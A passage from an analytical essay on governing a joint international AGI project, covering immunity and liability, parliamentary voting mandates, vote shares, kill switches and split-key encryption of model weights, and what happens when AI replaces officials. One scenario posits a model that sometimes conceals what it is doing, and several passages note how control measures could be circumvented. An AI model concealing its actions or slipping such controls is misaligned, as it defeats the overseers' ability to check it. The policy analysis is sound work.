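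The ruling came almost 15 months after the vote. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the members had chosen his successor in July 2002 (Gordon, 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). The OPCW paid the small award from its own budget, so the United States bore about a fifth of it. The judgment set a useful precedent because a tribunal for employees had overruled the assembled member states. But a government that wanted to remove the director of an AGI project would gladly pay that much.

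An American president can now dismiss most regulators with an email, but the United States needed months of diplomacy and dozens of votes to remove Bustani. It would need fewer votes in a project with nine founders, most of them allies that depend on it for defence.

### Claims against a joint AGI project

| Claimant | Example | Against the project | Against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured person | The project's model shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | No national court, unless the treaty or the project waives immunity | The company that built the model, or a state that controlled its use |
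| Dismissed scientist | A researcher reports a flaw and loses her job | A staff tribunal, if the project has accepted one | An ordinary employment court, if a contractor employed her |
| Non-member state | The project's model breaks into a government's networks | No international court, unless the treaty provides one | The International Court of Justice, for members that accept its jurisdiction |

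The injured person would probably do best to sue the company, because the project's contractors would have no immunity of their own unless the treaty gave it to them. But American courts protect a contractor that built military equipment to the government's precise specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about. It is uncertain whether that defence extends to an AI model, whose behaviour nobody can specify precisely. The US government could also invoke the state secrets privilege.

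The scientist's rights would depend on whether the project or a contractor employed her, so two researchers doing the same work might have to go to different courts.

The non-member state would find this hardest. Only states can be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice, so the non-member state could not sue the project there. Seven of the nine founders accept the court's jurisdiction in advance, with reservations, but the United States and South Korea do not. The court also refuses to decide a case if it would first have to judge a state that is not before it. Portugal's 1995 case against Australia over East Timor failed because the court would have had to judge Indonesia's conduct first. If the United States had launched the cyberattack with the project's model, a case against Britain or Japan for helping might fail for the same reason.

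### Terms that would help

The founders could waive the project's immunity in advance for claims over death, injury and property damage. They would need to word the waiver carefully, since judges did not treat even the IFC's clause as a waiver of the villagers' claims. The founders would also need to provide money to pay successful claims. The International Tin Council, which propped up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, and Britain's highest court later ruled that its creditors could not recover its debts from the member governments.

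A 1972 treaty on damage from space objects offers a better model. If a satellite causes damage on the ground, the claimant does not have to prove fault. If an international organisation launched the satellite and fails to pay within six months, the claimant can demand the money from member states that have joined the treaty. Governments might accept a similar arrangement for AGI if they could cap the total liability.

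A broad waiver would let a rival pay for lawsuits to slow the project down or obtain secret documents. The founders could reduce this danger by allowing claims for money but not orders to stop or release a model, and by sending all claims to a single court.

That court could be a standing tribunal created by the treaty, with security-cleared judges and its own technical experts. It could hear claims from outsiders as well as staff, and order the project to suspend a model while it considered a case. The EU's highest court already cancels unlawful decisions by EU institutions and can make them pay for damage, so governments have accepted such oversight before. A tribunal would be slow compared with a takeoff, and its judges and their clerks would give spies more targets. Members could also disable it by blocking the appointment of judges. The United States did this to the appeal body of the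 World Trade Organization, which became unable to hear cases in December 2019. The treaty could prevent this by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive.

Compulsory jurisdiction would require the founders to accept a court's rulings in disputes with each other and with the project. They could let non-members bring cases too, if those non-members accepted the same duties. Compulsory jurisdiction would probably be the hardest term to obtain. In 2005 the United States left an agreement that let states sue each other over the treatment of detained foreigners, after it lost a case about Mexicans on death row. A notice period during which the court could still hear claims over earlier events would make leaving less attractive, but it might also deter some governments from joining.

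The director needs protection too. The treaty could allow dismissal only for stated reasons and after a hearing before independent judges. It could also require each member to pay several years' dues in advance, so that none could threaten to withhold them. But limiting dismissal this way would make it harder to remove an incompetent or dangerous director. Allowing immediate suspension, with a hearing within days, would limit that risk without giving one large contributor the final decision.

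## Can national parliaments control how their governments vote in an international body?

Few people could take an international AGI project to court, so citizens of the member states would have to influence it mainly through their governments' votes on its board. Some parliaments already limit how their governments may vote in international bodies by giving them instructions called parliamentary mandates. Denmark has used mandates in the European Union since the 1970s, Germany uses them in the eurozone's rescue fund, and the US Congress writes them into laws on the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

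### From voters to engineers

A citizen's wishes would have to pass through six links to reach the people who train the models.

| Link | Means of control | How control or information is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Voters to parliament | Elections | One vote covers every issue, and secret matters never reach the campaign |
| Parliament to government | Questions, budgets, votes of no confidence | Ministers hold the files, and the majority often wants to protect its own government |
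| Government to delegate | Instructions and recall | The delegate knows the negotiations better than the minister does |
| Delegate to board | One vote among several | Other members can outvote the delegate, and private bargaining hides who gave way |
| Board to director | Appointment, budget, approval of major decisions | The board meets only occasionally and relies on the director's reports |
| Director to staff | Orders and inspections | Engineers choose which tests to run and which results to pass on |

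In a national project, the government gives the director orders directly, so the chain has only four links. Suppose each link passes on the voters' wishes correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The wishes then get through four links about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), compared with about 26 per cent for six links (0.8⁶).

Governments control their delegates quite firmly because they can recall them or change their instructions at any time. In a secret project, parliament's control over the government would probably be the weakest link, because ministers could withhold the evidence that members of parliament needed to judge a vote.

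### Dahl's argument

Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, concluded in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He had argued in *On Democracy* (1998) that citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in long-established democracies, and find it far harder to control an international body. To match a national democracy, the body would need citizens who knew and cared as much about its decisions as about those made at home. It would also need leaders who debated the alternatives in public, parties or candidates who competed for office, and elected representatives who controlled its officials. The EU has elections and a parliament, but Dahl thought bargaining among politicians and officials still settled its crucial decisions.

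Dahl also saw no fair way to divide votes between large and small countries. Americans make up about 45 per cent of the people in the nine countries of Forethought's Intelsat plan, so allocating votes by population would give them nearly a majority. If each government had one vote, a New Zealander would have more than 60 times an American's influence. Governments can agree on a compromise, but Dahl thought the losers would probably accept decisions made under it only if they shared an identity and political culture with the winners, which might take generations to develop.

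### Two replies

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, objects that critics like Dahl compare international bodies with an ideal that no country achieves. Real democracies keep courts, central banks and technical regulators at a distance from voters, partly because most people have little time to study what these institutions do. The EU is most independent in these same fields. It has little money of its own and almost no power to coerce, and its ordinary laws need at least 70 per cent of its governments' weighted votes. Moravcsik therefore finds no serious democratic deficit in the EU.

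Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, reply that even a minimal democracy needs rivals who compete for leadership and offer different policies, and that the EU lacks such competition. Voters who disliked an international AGI project's approach to risk would likewise have no opposition to elect.

Moravcsik doubts that his favourable verdict applies to international bodies in general, because it depends on member governments being democratic, competent and still influential. It would apply poorly to an AGI project, which might be powerful, fast and secret. His method is still useful, because it means comparing the project with a real classified programme, such as the Manhattan Project, which voters knew nothing about, rather than with an ideal parliament.

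Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, agree with Dahl that global democracy cannot be achieved, but propose a different standard for deciding whether an institution has the right to rule. The institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persistently violate basic human rights, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative could provide much better, and must broadly keep to its own procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its aims. They presume that an institution that persistently withholds such information is illegitimate.

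Independent groups would do most of the monitoring under this standard, and national parliaments would impose the penalties. For a classified AGI project, parliaments would also have to do much of the monitoring.

### Denmark: no majority against

Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, was the first national parliament in Europe to set up a mandate system, according to its publication *The European Affairs Committee*. Before agreeing to an important EU measure in Brussels, a minister must present the government's negotiating position to this committee. According to the Folketing's *Europaudvalgets konsoliderede beretninger*, a compilation of the committee's procedures, the chair adds up the seats held in the whole parliament by the parties that have clearly objected, rather than holding a formal vote. The position fails if those parties hold at least 90 of the 179 seats. A party that stays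 silent or misses the meeting does not count as opposed.

The mandate is not legally binding. Its force comes from the threat of a no-confidence vote, which a minister can be fairly sure of avoiding by staying within the mandate. This threat gives the committee power because most Danish governments since 1973 have lacked a majority of their own. The same rules would restrain ministers much less in a country where one party usually controls both parliament and government.

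The Danish parliament's European Affairs Committee seldom has to reject a minister's position. Schymik, in *Der Europaausschuss des dänischen Folketing*, finds that the committee influences ministers less by blocking them than by making them defend their plans in person. *Parliamentary scrutiny of EU law proposals in Denmark*, which examined decisions from 2006 to 2008, finds that mandates depend on the parties whose support a minority government needs. These parties tend to want a mandate when they fear that the government will collude with its partners abroad. Ministers avoid proposing what they expect the committee to reject, so counting rejections would understate its influence. But the lack of rejections could also mean that the committee asks for little, so it is hard to say how often mandates change an outcome.

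In late 1982 the committee refused to let the government accept a common fisheries policy that the other nine members had agreed on. Denmark held out until January 1983, when it obtained better terms. Parliament had less success with NATO. Between 1982 and 1988 a majority repeatedly made the government record its dissent from the alliance's nuclear policy, often in footnotes to joint statements, but the first new American missiles still arrived in Europe in 1983. A mandate can evidently change the result when the other members need that country's consent. Otherwise it may only put the country's dissent on record.

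### Germany: no approval, no vote in favour

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) lends to eurozone governments in financial trouble, and Germany's share of the risk is about €190 billion. In September 2011, in a case about an earlier rescue fund and aid to Greece, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that elected members must keep control of basic budget decisions. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must therefore approve each large aid measure separately.

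The Bundestag's *Act on Financial Participation in the European Stability Mechanism* (2012) bars Germany's representative from voting for a new loan programme, or abstaining, until the full Bundestag has approved it. Without that approval, the representative must attend and vote no. Attendance matters because many major ESM decisions require unanimity only among the members who vote, and abstentions do not block them. The Budget Committee has a similar veto over lesser matters, such as significant changes to the terms of a loan.

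The government wanted a faster and more secret procedure, and a 2011 law let a panel of nine members decide for the Bundestag when the government said that a measure was urgent or confidential. Two members of the Bundestag sued, and in February 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected most of the arrangement (*Application in Organstreit proceedings regarding the Bundestag's right of participation/EFSF successful*, 2012). The court held that urgency did not justify the panel, because rescue measures took a lot of preparation and convening only nine people saved little effort. Confidentiality justified it only for buying government bonds from investors, since even news of the plan could make such a purchase fail. The panel also had to reflect the parties' relative strength in the Bundestag, and the government had to inform the whole Bundestag as soon as the need for secrecy ended.

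In September 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the country to ratify the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) treaty on two conditions, set out in *Applications for the issue of temporary injunctions to prevent the ratification* (2012). Germany's liability could not rise above its agreed share without German consent, and the ESM's secrecy rules could not keep information from the German parliament. The ESM's members accepted both conditions in a joint declaration. A parliament can thus win a right to information before its country joins, while the other members still need that country's signature.

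### The United States: instructions by statute

Congress passes laws that tell the Treasury how to instruct the American directors at the World Bank and the IMF to use their "voice and vote", but no congressional committee approves each vote. A 1977 law requires the directors to oppose loans to governments that grossly violate human rights, unless the money would meet people's basic needs. Under a 1989 law, they may not support a development project that would significantly affect the environment unless an environmental assessment has been available for at least 120 days. The World Bank began to require and publish such assessments partly because of that law. But most of the loans the United States opposes go ahead, because it has only about a sixth of the votes at the Bank's main lending arm.

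Presidents have resisted some of these instructions. In June 2009 Barack Obama signed a law containing new ones but said he would not let them restrict his conduct of foreign negotiations. The House responded the next month by voting 429 to 2 for a measure meant to make him comply.

Congress has more power when an international decision needs its consent. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double its permanent resources and give countries such as China a larger share of the votes. The changes needed the approval of members with 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with almost 17 per cent, could block them. Obama supported them, but Congress did not consent until 18 December 2015, which held up for five years a reform that nearly every other member wanted. Congress also changed IMF policy by requiring the administration to press for the end of an exception that had let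 the IMF lend Greece unusually large sums. The IMF abolished the exception the next month.

### A decision in 72 hours

Suppose hackers are attacking hospitals and power grids in several member states. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the director of an international AGI project asks the board to deploy a new model that can find and repair the weaknesses the hackers are exploiting. The board must decide by 6 p.m. on Monday. Classified tests show that the model works but sometimes conceals what it is doing. No parliament has a procedure for such a vote, so this example uses the Danish rules for the EU, the German rules for the ESM and the American rules for the World Bank. It also assumes that Denmark has joined the project, although it is not one of the nine founding members Forethought proposes.

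Denmark's European Affairs Committee could act in time. It normally receives papers eight days ahead, but it can hold an extraordinary meeting behind closed doors. Members who disclose especially sensitive information may face prosecution. The minister could explain the proposal on Sunday, and the chair could count the objections within hours. But members who do not object are counted as consenting, so those who stayed silent because they had not had time to understand the tests would in effect be supporting deployment. The government might also classify the decision as foreign and security policy, in which case the EU rules would only require it to inform the committee. The constitution would require the government to consult a separate Foreign Policy Committee on a major decision, but that committee has no veto.

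In Germany, the full Bundestag might just manage to decide by Monday evening. It met on Sunday 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine. In July 2015 it approved negotiations on a new loan for Greece four days after eurozone leaders had agreed to them. The test results would be hard to keep secret among more than 600 members, so the government would probably prefer a small panel. The court's reasoning would allow one if the plan would fail once the attackers learned of it, but not merely because time was short. If neither the Bundestag nor a lawful panel had approved by Monday evening, Germany would have to vote no.

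Even the German panel might not see the evidence. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court let the government withhold lists of surveillance targets supplied by the United States from a Bundestag inquiry, because the United States had not agreed to share them. The project's treaty would therefore have to specify in advance what delegates could show their parliaments. The Bundestag would also need a new law giving it a veto over deployment, since its rights over the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) come from its control of the budget.

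Congress could act in time only if it agreed with the president, as it did in September 2001, when both houses authorised military force three days after the terrorist attacks. To stop a president who wanted to deploy the model, Congress would have to pass a law and override a veto by Monday evening. A few of its leaders might receive a classified briefing, but they could not change the vote. The American delegate would follow the president's orders unless an existing statute forbade it. A waiting period like the one in the 1989 environmental law would forbid it, even if hospitals were losing power.

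The default rule when a parliament misses the deadline therefore matters more than how fast the parliament can meet. If the legislature had not decided in time, the Danish government could vote for deployment, the German government would have to vote against it, and the American president would choose how to vote.

### Mandates fixed in advance

A parliament can avoid a rushed decision by setting its conditions before a crisis. Denmark does this for some technical EU rules. The government sends parliament a "standard mandate" that describes how it will vote on a group of related measures, and reports once a year on how it voted. A standing mandate for AGI could let a delegate support deployment only if independent evaluators had finished certain tests, the model would have no access to weapons, and the board could shut it down. The delegate could always vote for a pause without further approval.

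Someone must still judge whether the model meets the conditions, and the evidence would come mostly from the project that wants to deploy it. Conditions can also become outdated quickly, because a parliament might forbid the dangerous abilities it knows about but not one that appears six months later. A standing mandate for AGI should therefore expire within months unless parliament renews it.

Parliament could also let the government act first and seek approval afterwards. German law permits this when soldiers must be sent abroad at once, and the government must bring them home if the Bundestag refuses. But in 2015 the Constitutional Court held that the government need not seek approval for a mission that is already over. Similarly, an AI model might finish its work or cause harm before a parliament could vote.

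### Secret committees

A small committee with security clearances could judge a model over a weekend only if it had technical staff who had followed the project for months. Its members would also need deputies. The German court noted that the nine-member panel had none, so a few absences could have left it unable to decide. Under the ESM law, the current panel can reject the government's claim that a matter is confidential and so send the decision back to the Budget Committee or the full Bundestag. An AGI committee should have the same power, because a government that could choose a friendlier or smaller audience by claiming secrecy would be tempted to do so often.

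### Room to bargain

Tight mandates make agreement harder. If a compromise needed the consent of all nine parliaments, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of approving it, all nine would approve it about 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). Delegates might then have to seek new instructions from home while a rival project continued. Publishing a mandate can also weaken a delegate's position, because the other governments learn the least that the delegate may accept. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by David Stasavage, who found that negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which makes a breakdown more likely.

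A mandate can also help a negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a delegate who plainly cannot concede more may get a better deal. This works best when only one side is constrained, because several delegates with incompatible mandates may be unable to agree.

Denmark tries to protect both parliament's influence and the government's freedom to negotiate. Ministers tell a parliamentary committee whether they attach "weight", "great weight" or "decisive weight" to a demand. They will vote against a proposal only if it fails to meet a demand of decisive weight, and they may need a new mandate if the negotiations move far from the original one. On an AGI board, a parliament could give decisive weight to a few safety conditions and leave matters such as prices and hiring to its delegate.

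## Do rival member states restrain each other, and does that protect citizens?

Citizens who cannot control how their government votes on an AGI board may still be protected if other member governments distrust that government. Forethought's argument relies on this distrust, because members that feared domination would refuse to join without safeguards. Each would want information about what the project was doing, a veto over the most dangerous decisions, and a physical means of stopping a partner that broke the rules. These safeguards could protect citizens even if nobody on the board cared about foreigners' rights. James Madison defended the separate branches of American government on similar grounds in 1788, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

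Frightened states can secure safeguards only if they have something to bargain with. America's allies could threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or start a rival programme modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Forethought thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of nearly everything and so give up little. But the allies would therefore gain little. Their bargaining power would probably peak before the United States had enough chips to finish AGI alone, so they would need working safeguards by then.

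### Who would win a vote

In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States holds 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, which are those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Other investors can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals cannot vote.

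Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, can make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders can therefore block a major decision, and the United States can block one alone because the other members can't reach two-thirds without it.

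If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from others to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders together could provide just enough, bringing the total to 67 per cent. But equity bought by companies carries no votes, so the American share of the votes rises as companies buy more.

| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Two-thirds without any ally? |
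|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | No |
| 77 points: companies hold all 23 on sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| 67 points: as above, and countries in good standing do not vote either | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States would reach a two-thirds majority once companies held 22 of the 23 points, or just 12 of them if countries in good standing had no votes. Forethought does not settle whether those countries would vote. It gives votes only to countries, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without joining. If unsold shares did not count either, the United States might begin with a two-thirds majority and lose it only as other governments invested.

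The founder rule would then be the only limit on American control of major decisions. It appears in Forethought's main text but not in the draft treaty in the appendix, which requires just two-thirds of the votes. Under that draft, an American government with 67.5 per cent of the votes could deploy a model, decide which countries were in good standing, and amend the treaty to remove the other safeguards. The omission may be a mistake in unfinished work, but the treaty's text would bind the founders.

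Even with the founder rule, the allies could only block decisions. The draft treats enforcing the agreement as a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself. Neither version specifies whether using an unreleased model inside the project counts as deploying it, although the project might use such a model to automate its own research. Some founders might not have a seat on the board, because seats go only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the eight allies divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 per cent.

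### Kill switches and split keys

Forethought adds kill switches for the leaders of all nine founders, because votes would not stop a government that seized the data centres. To stop the host from disconnecting the switches, engineers could design the machines to shut down whenever any founder's regular signal stopped arriving. But then anyone who jammed one founder's signal could halt the project.

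The allies must also be willing to use the switches. A shutdown would cost every member money, might disable services that people depend on, and could provoke the United States. A prime minister might accept these consequences to stop a takeover, but would be very unlikely to accept them to end a secret surveillance programme.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, acknowledges that the United States might reject shared switches. It offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Unless the allies owned a large fraction, this variant would slow a takeover but not stop it.

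Forethought suggests protecting the model weights with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, a very long number, and split the key among the founders. In the simplest version, any two founders can recover it. The project draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key and gives each founder one point on the line. Two founders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one founder can't do this alone because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

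To require six founders, the project would use the curve *f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵, where *K* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Any six points determine the curve. If the project does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, five points reveal nothing about *K*.

This protects a model in storage much better than one in use. Chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, so the host might copy the weights once six founders had unlocked them. Some chips decrypt data only inside the processor, which makes copying harder, but American companies design most of these chips and the host would have physical control of the hardware. The founders would also have to trust whoever created the key not to keep a copy.

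Splitting the key equally would give the allies more power than their votes do. Six of them could unlock the model without the United States and run it on the half of the chips outside American territory. An American president might object to this even more than to the kill switches.

### How the real Intelsat changed

Forethought borrowed weighted voting from the original Intelsat, where America's partners gained a good deal of control within a decade. The interim agreement of August 1964 (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61 per cent of the votes, which were cast by Comsat, a private company created under an act of Congress. Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17 per cent, so their joining could not reduce the American share below about 50.6 per cent (61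 × 0.83).

Fourteen important matters, including budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 points on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points together, so Comsat, which cast the American votes, needed some European support. At least seven European members would have had to vote together to block Comsat. For some matters the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, so the Europeans could only delay those decisions.

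The partners also had a right to information. Comsat managed the satellites, but it had to give any representative on the governing committee the information he needed for his work, and committee members could inspect its accounts. Forethought's draft treaty has no similar clause, and a founder that cannot find out what the project is doing will not know when to use its veto or kill switch.

The 1964 agreement committed its members to negotiate permanent terms. Abbott Washburn, who took over the American delegation at the end of 1969, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the negotiations took 27 months. The main question was how much control the United States would give up over an organisation it had dominated. The negotiations produced the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971),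 which took effect in February 1973.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1971 agreement | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | No more than 40% | 52%, or more if companies hold equity |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders |
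| Can the United States block them alone? | Yes | No, it needs three other governors if all the rest agree | Yes |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff | One or more contracted companies |

The 1971 agreement also let members penalise a powerful state. An assembly in which each country had one vote could find that a member had broken its obligations and treat it as having left the organisation.

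The United States accepted all this partly because it expected its position to weaken anyway. Washburn said Comsat's managers knew foreign traffic would grow faster than American traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds that American negotiators in 1964 knowingly traded later influence for early control. It warns that the United States may refuse a similar trade over AGI if it expects its lead to grow. The draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI to agree on permanent terms, and by then a fast takeoff might have left the allies with no bargaining power.

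Satellites were also an easier case because Intelsat's rules did not apply to separate systems that members built solely for national security, and armed forces launched their own satellites. The partners therefore shared control of a commercial telephone network, while the uses they had most reason to fear stayed under national control. AGI's civilian and military uses cannot be separated so easily, since a model that designs medicines might also design weapons.

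Intelsat's partners could not always restrain the United States, even on commercial matters. A member that wanted a separate international system had to submit it for review, but the findings were only recommendations. In a 1985 interview, just after American regulators had approved private competitors, Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if the other members, by then more than a hundred, found that the competitors would seriously harm Intelsat.

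### Governments with a common opponent at home

Governments that distrust each other may still want the same freedom from their own parliaments. Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, argues that international cooperation usually strengthens national leaders against legislatures, interest groups and the public. Leaders who meet in private can form "executive cartels", in which each helps the others escape control at home. On this view, the EU's democratic deficit is part of its design. Ten years later Moravcsik judged that this deficit was not serious, which is compatible with his earlier claim that leaders gain power.

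He identifies four things that leaders gain, and an AGI project could provide all of them. They control the initiative, because only governments can put proposals to an international board. They can change which institutions decide, replacing a national law with a vote among ministers. They have better information than their critics, and in a classified project the gap would be very wide. They gain new justifications, since a minister can say that the allies insisted. A parliament that received a finished AGI treaty would have to accept it whole or risk its country being excluded from the technology.

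Moravcsik tests the theory on four episodes in European integration: the restructuring of the coal and steel industries, the Treaty of Rome, the common trade policy, and the European Monetary System, which linked exchange rates from 1979. He concludes that collusion among leaders played an important part in each. In 1978, for example, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had a few trusted advisers draft the plan for the monetary system and kept Germany's central bank largely out of it. But the bank later secured a private assurance from Schmidt's government that it could stop supporting weak currencies if supporting them threatened price stability in Germany.

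All four episodes come from one organisation and mostly concern economic policy. Koenig-Archibugi (2004) tested a related theory on the EU's common foreign and security policy, which is closer to AGI. In "collusive delegation", governments hand powers to an international body partly to get round opponents at home. He examined how much authority each government wanted the EU to have, and found only that collusive delegation can be a significant factor. Other motives, such as a wish for more weight in the world, also lead governments to cooperate.

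Thomas Schelling argued that a government can gain in negotiations from being constrained at home, which implies that leaders would want tighter domestic control. Moravcsik thinks that leaders usually care more about domestic politics and so prefer looser control. For AGI, much would depend on the issue. A government would welcome a strict parliament when bargaining over its share of the profits, but not when it wanted to use a model on its own citizens.

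### The Five Eyes

Five of the nine proposed founders already run a secret project together. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepted communications in an arrangement known as the Five Eyes. *Intelligence Communities, Peer Constraints, and the Law* (Deeks, 2016) describes how they divide the work by region, so that Australia, for example, covers parts of Asia. They also exchange staff and follow joint rules for the most sensitive material.

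Critics suspect that such partners help each other evade the law, and some evidence supports them. A leaked 2007 memo showed that Britain had agreed to let the US National Security Agency keep and analyse the phone numbers and email addresses of Britons it had not targeted. In 2013 a Canadian judge, Richard Mosley, found that his country's intelligence service had deliberately not told him that it would ask Five Eyes partners to intercept Canadians' communications abroad.

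Deeks accepts that this happens but argues that partners also impose "real, though modest" limits on each other. An agency that needs a foreign service's help may have to accept that country's legal restrictions. Unlike most judges and legislators, a foreign service also understands the operations in detail, and it can object in private. Canada's signals agency, for instance, stopped sending its partners some phone and internet records after discovering that it had not properly concealed Canadians' identities. Similarly, when the first Trump administration considered sending a suspected al-Qaida member to Guantánamo Bay, some allies had already sought assurances about prisoners captured with their help, according to Lawfare's *Foreign Constraints on the Trump Administration*.

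Limits of this kind usually begin with a court, a law or a leak in the partner's own country. The Canadian agency changed its practice because Canadian law protects Canadians' privacy. Deeks expects such limits to grow as services face more lawsuits and disclosures, but sees them as a supplement to ordinary oversight. If all members of an AGI project had weak courts and obedient legislatures, they would have few legal restrictions to pass on to each other.

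The limits also fail when a partner values the relationship more than the principle. In 2018 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reported 232 cases after September 2001 in which British officers continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services that they knew or suspected were mistreating a prisoner. Britain needed American intelligence too much to risk losing it. The United States had already cut back the intelligence it shared with New Zealand in 1985, after New Zealand turned away an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons.

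A strong partner can also continue without the others' help. In November 2025 the press reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed the reports, and the strikes continued.

### What rivals would stop and what they would tolerate

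The other governments' reaction to an abuse would depend mainly on whether it threatened them.

| Abuse | Who is harmed | Likely response of the other governments |
|---|---|---|
| One member seizes the weights or data centres | Every other member | Resist, if they find out in time |
| The project's managers hide results from the board | Every member | Investigate and replace them |
| A member uses a model against its domestic opponents | Its own citizens | Protest, but act only if they fear being next |
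| Members classify accidents and disputes | Parliaments and voters | Cooperate |
| A model damages a country outside the project | Outsiders | Tolerate it unless the country can retaliate |
| All members use a model to watch their populations | Citizens everywhere | Take part |

Rivalry therefore protects well against a takeover by one member, the danger Forethought cares about most. It would also help citizens indirectly, since a president who had seized the only AGI would be very hard to remove at home.

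Repression inside a member state is harder to predict. NATO was founded to defend democracies, but its founding members in 1949 included Portugal, then ruled by the dictator António Salazar. Greece stayed in the alliance throughout its military dictatorship of 1967–1974 because the other members wanted its bases and armed forces. The Council of Europe, which had no military role, was stricter, and Greece left it in December 1969 to avoid suspension. An AGI project would be more like NATO, particularly if the repressive member were the United States, because the others would need it for computing power and defence.

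Countries outside the project would have little influence on it. If every country in the world were in good standing, India would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity from the reserved 10 per cent, too little for a seat on the board. The draft treaty promises these countries that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, but members would enforce the promise, and the United States could block them. Outside countries with nuclear weapons or important supplies could defend themselves by other means. The outsiders Grant and Keohane describe, who are affected by a decision but cannot punish anyone for it, would mostly be citizens of weaker states.

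Governments' interests diverge most clearly from those of citizens when every member wants surveillance. A national court such as Germany's Constitutional Court could still forbid its government to vote for a model that read private messages without limits, but the vote would fail only if three more founders also objected. The treaty could instead require unanimity for any use of a model on private communications, so that the member with the strictest courts set the limit for all. Even then, a government could do much of the same work with smaller models, which it could train outside the project because the draft treaty restricts only very large training runs.

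## Would the checks still bind once AI does the work of officials?

A court order, a statute or a treaty has an effect only when people carry it out. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that courts have "neither force nor will", and the marshals who enforce American federal judgments work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. When the Supreme Court ruled against Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, he returned them. If he had refused, he would have needed officials, managers and soldiers willing to keep running them illegally. If AI could do those jobs, a leader could defy a court with help from far fewer people.

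### Why leaders need willing people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Officers later testified that they had been ordered to drag legislators out of the building and had not obeyed. One colonel told reinforcements not to cross a bridge into the assembly's district. Meanwhile, 190 of the 300 legislators reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said that citizens' resistance and the reluctance of soldiers and police had allowed the legislators to vote quickly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) argues that the commanders' refusals probably prevented something much worse.

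Officials have several reasons to resist. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda from legal scholars (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), mentions that American law protects employees who refuse to break the law, that a later president's prosecutors may charge those who obey, and that people have their own moral and political commitments. Resistance usually takes milder forms than mutiny, such as asking for an order in writing, working slowly, resigning or telling a reporter.

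Soldiers and officials do not reliably refuse to take part in abuses or expose them. American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in March 1968, and the public did not learn of it until November 1969. CIA staff ran secret prisons for years. Reluctant officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, so AI that faithfully carried out lawful instructions could make a government more democratic.

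### What changes when AI does the work

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, agencies will build AI systems to obey their superiors and keep secrets. Such systems would not refuse an illegal order or leak it. They could also act too quickly for a judge to intervene, leaving victims to seek compensation afterwards. If one of them broke into a politician's computer, investigators might be unable to prove that a government agency was responsible.

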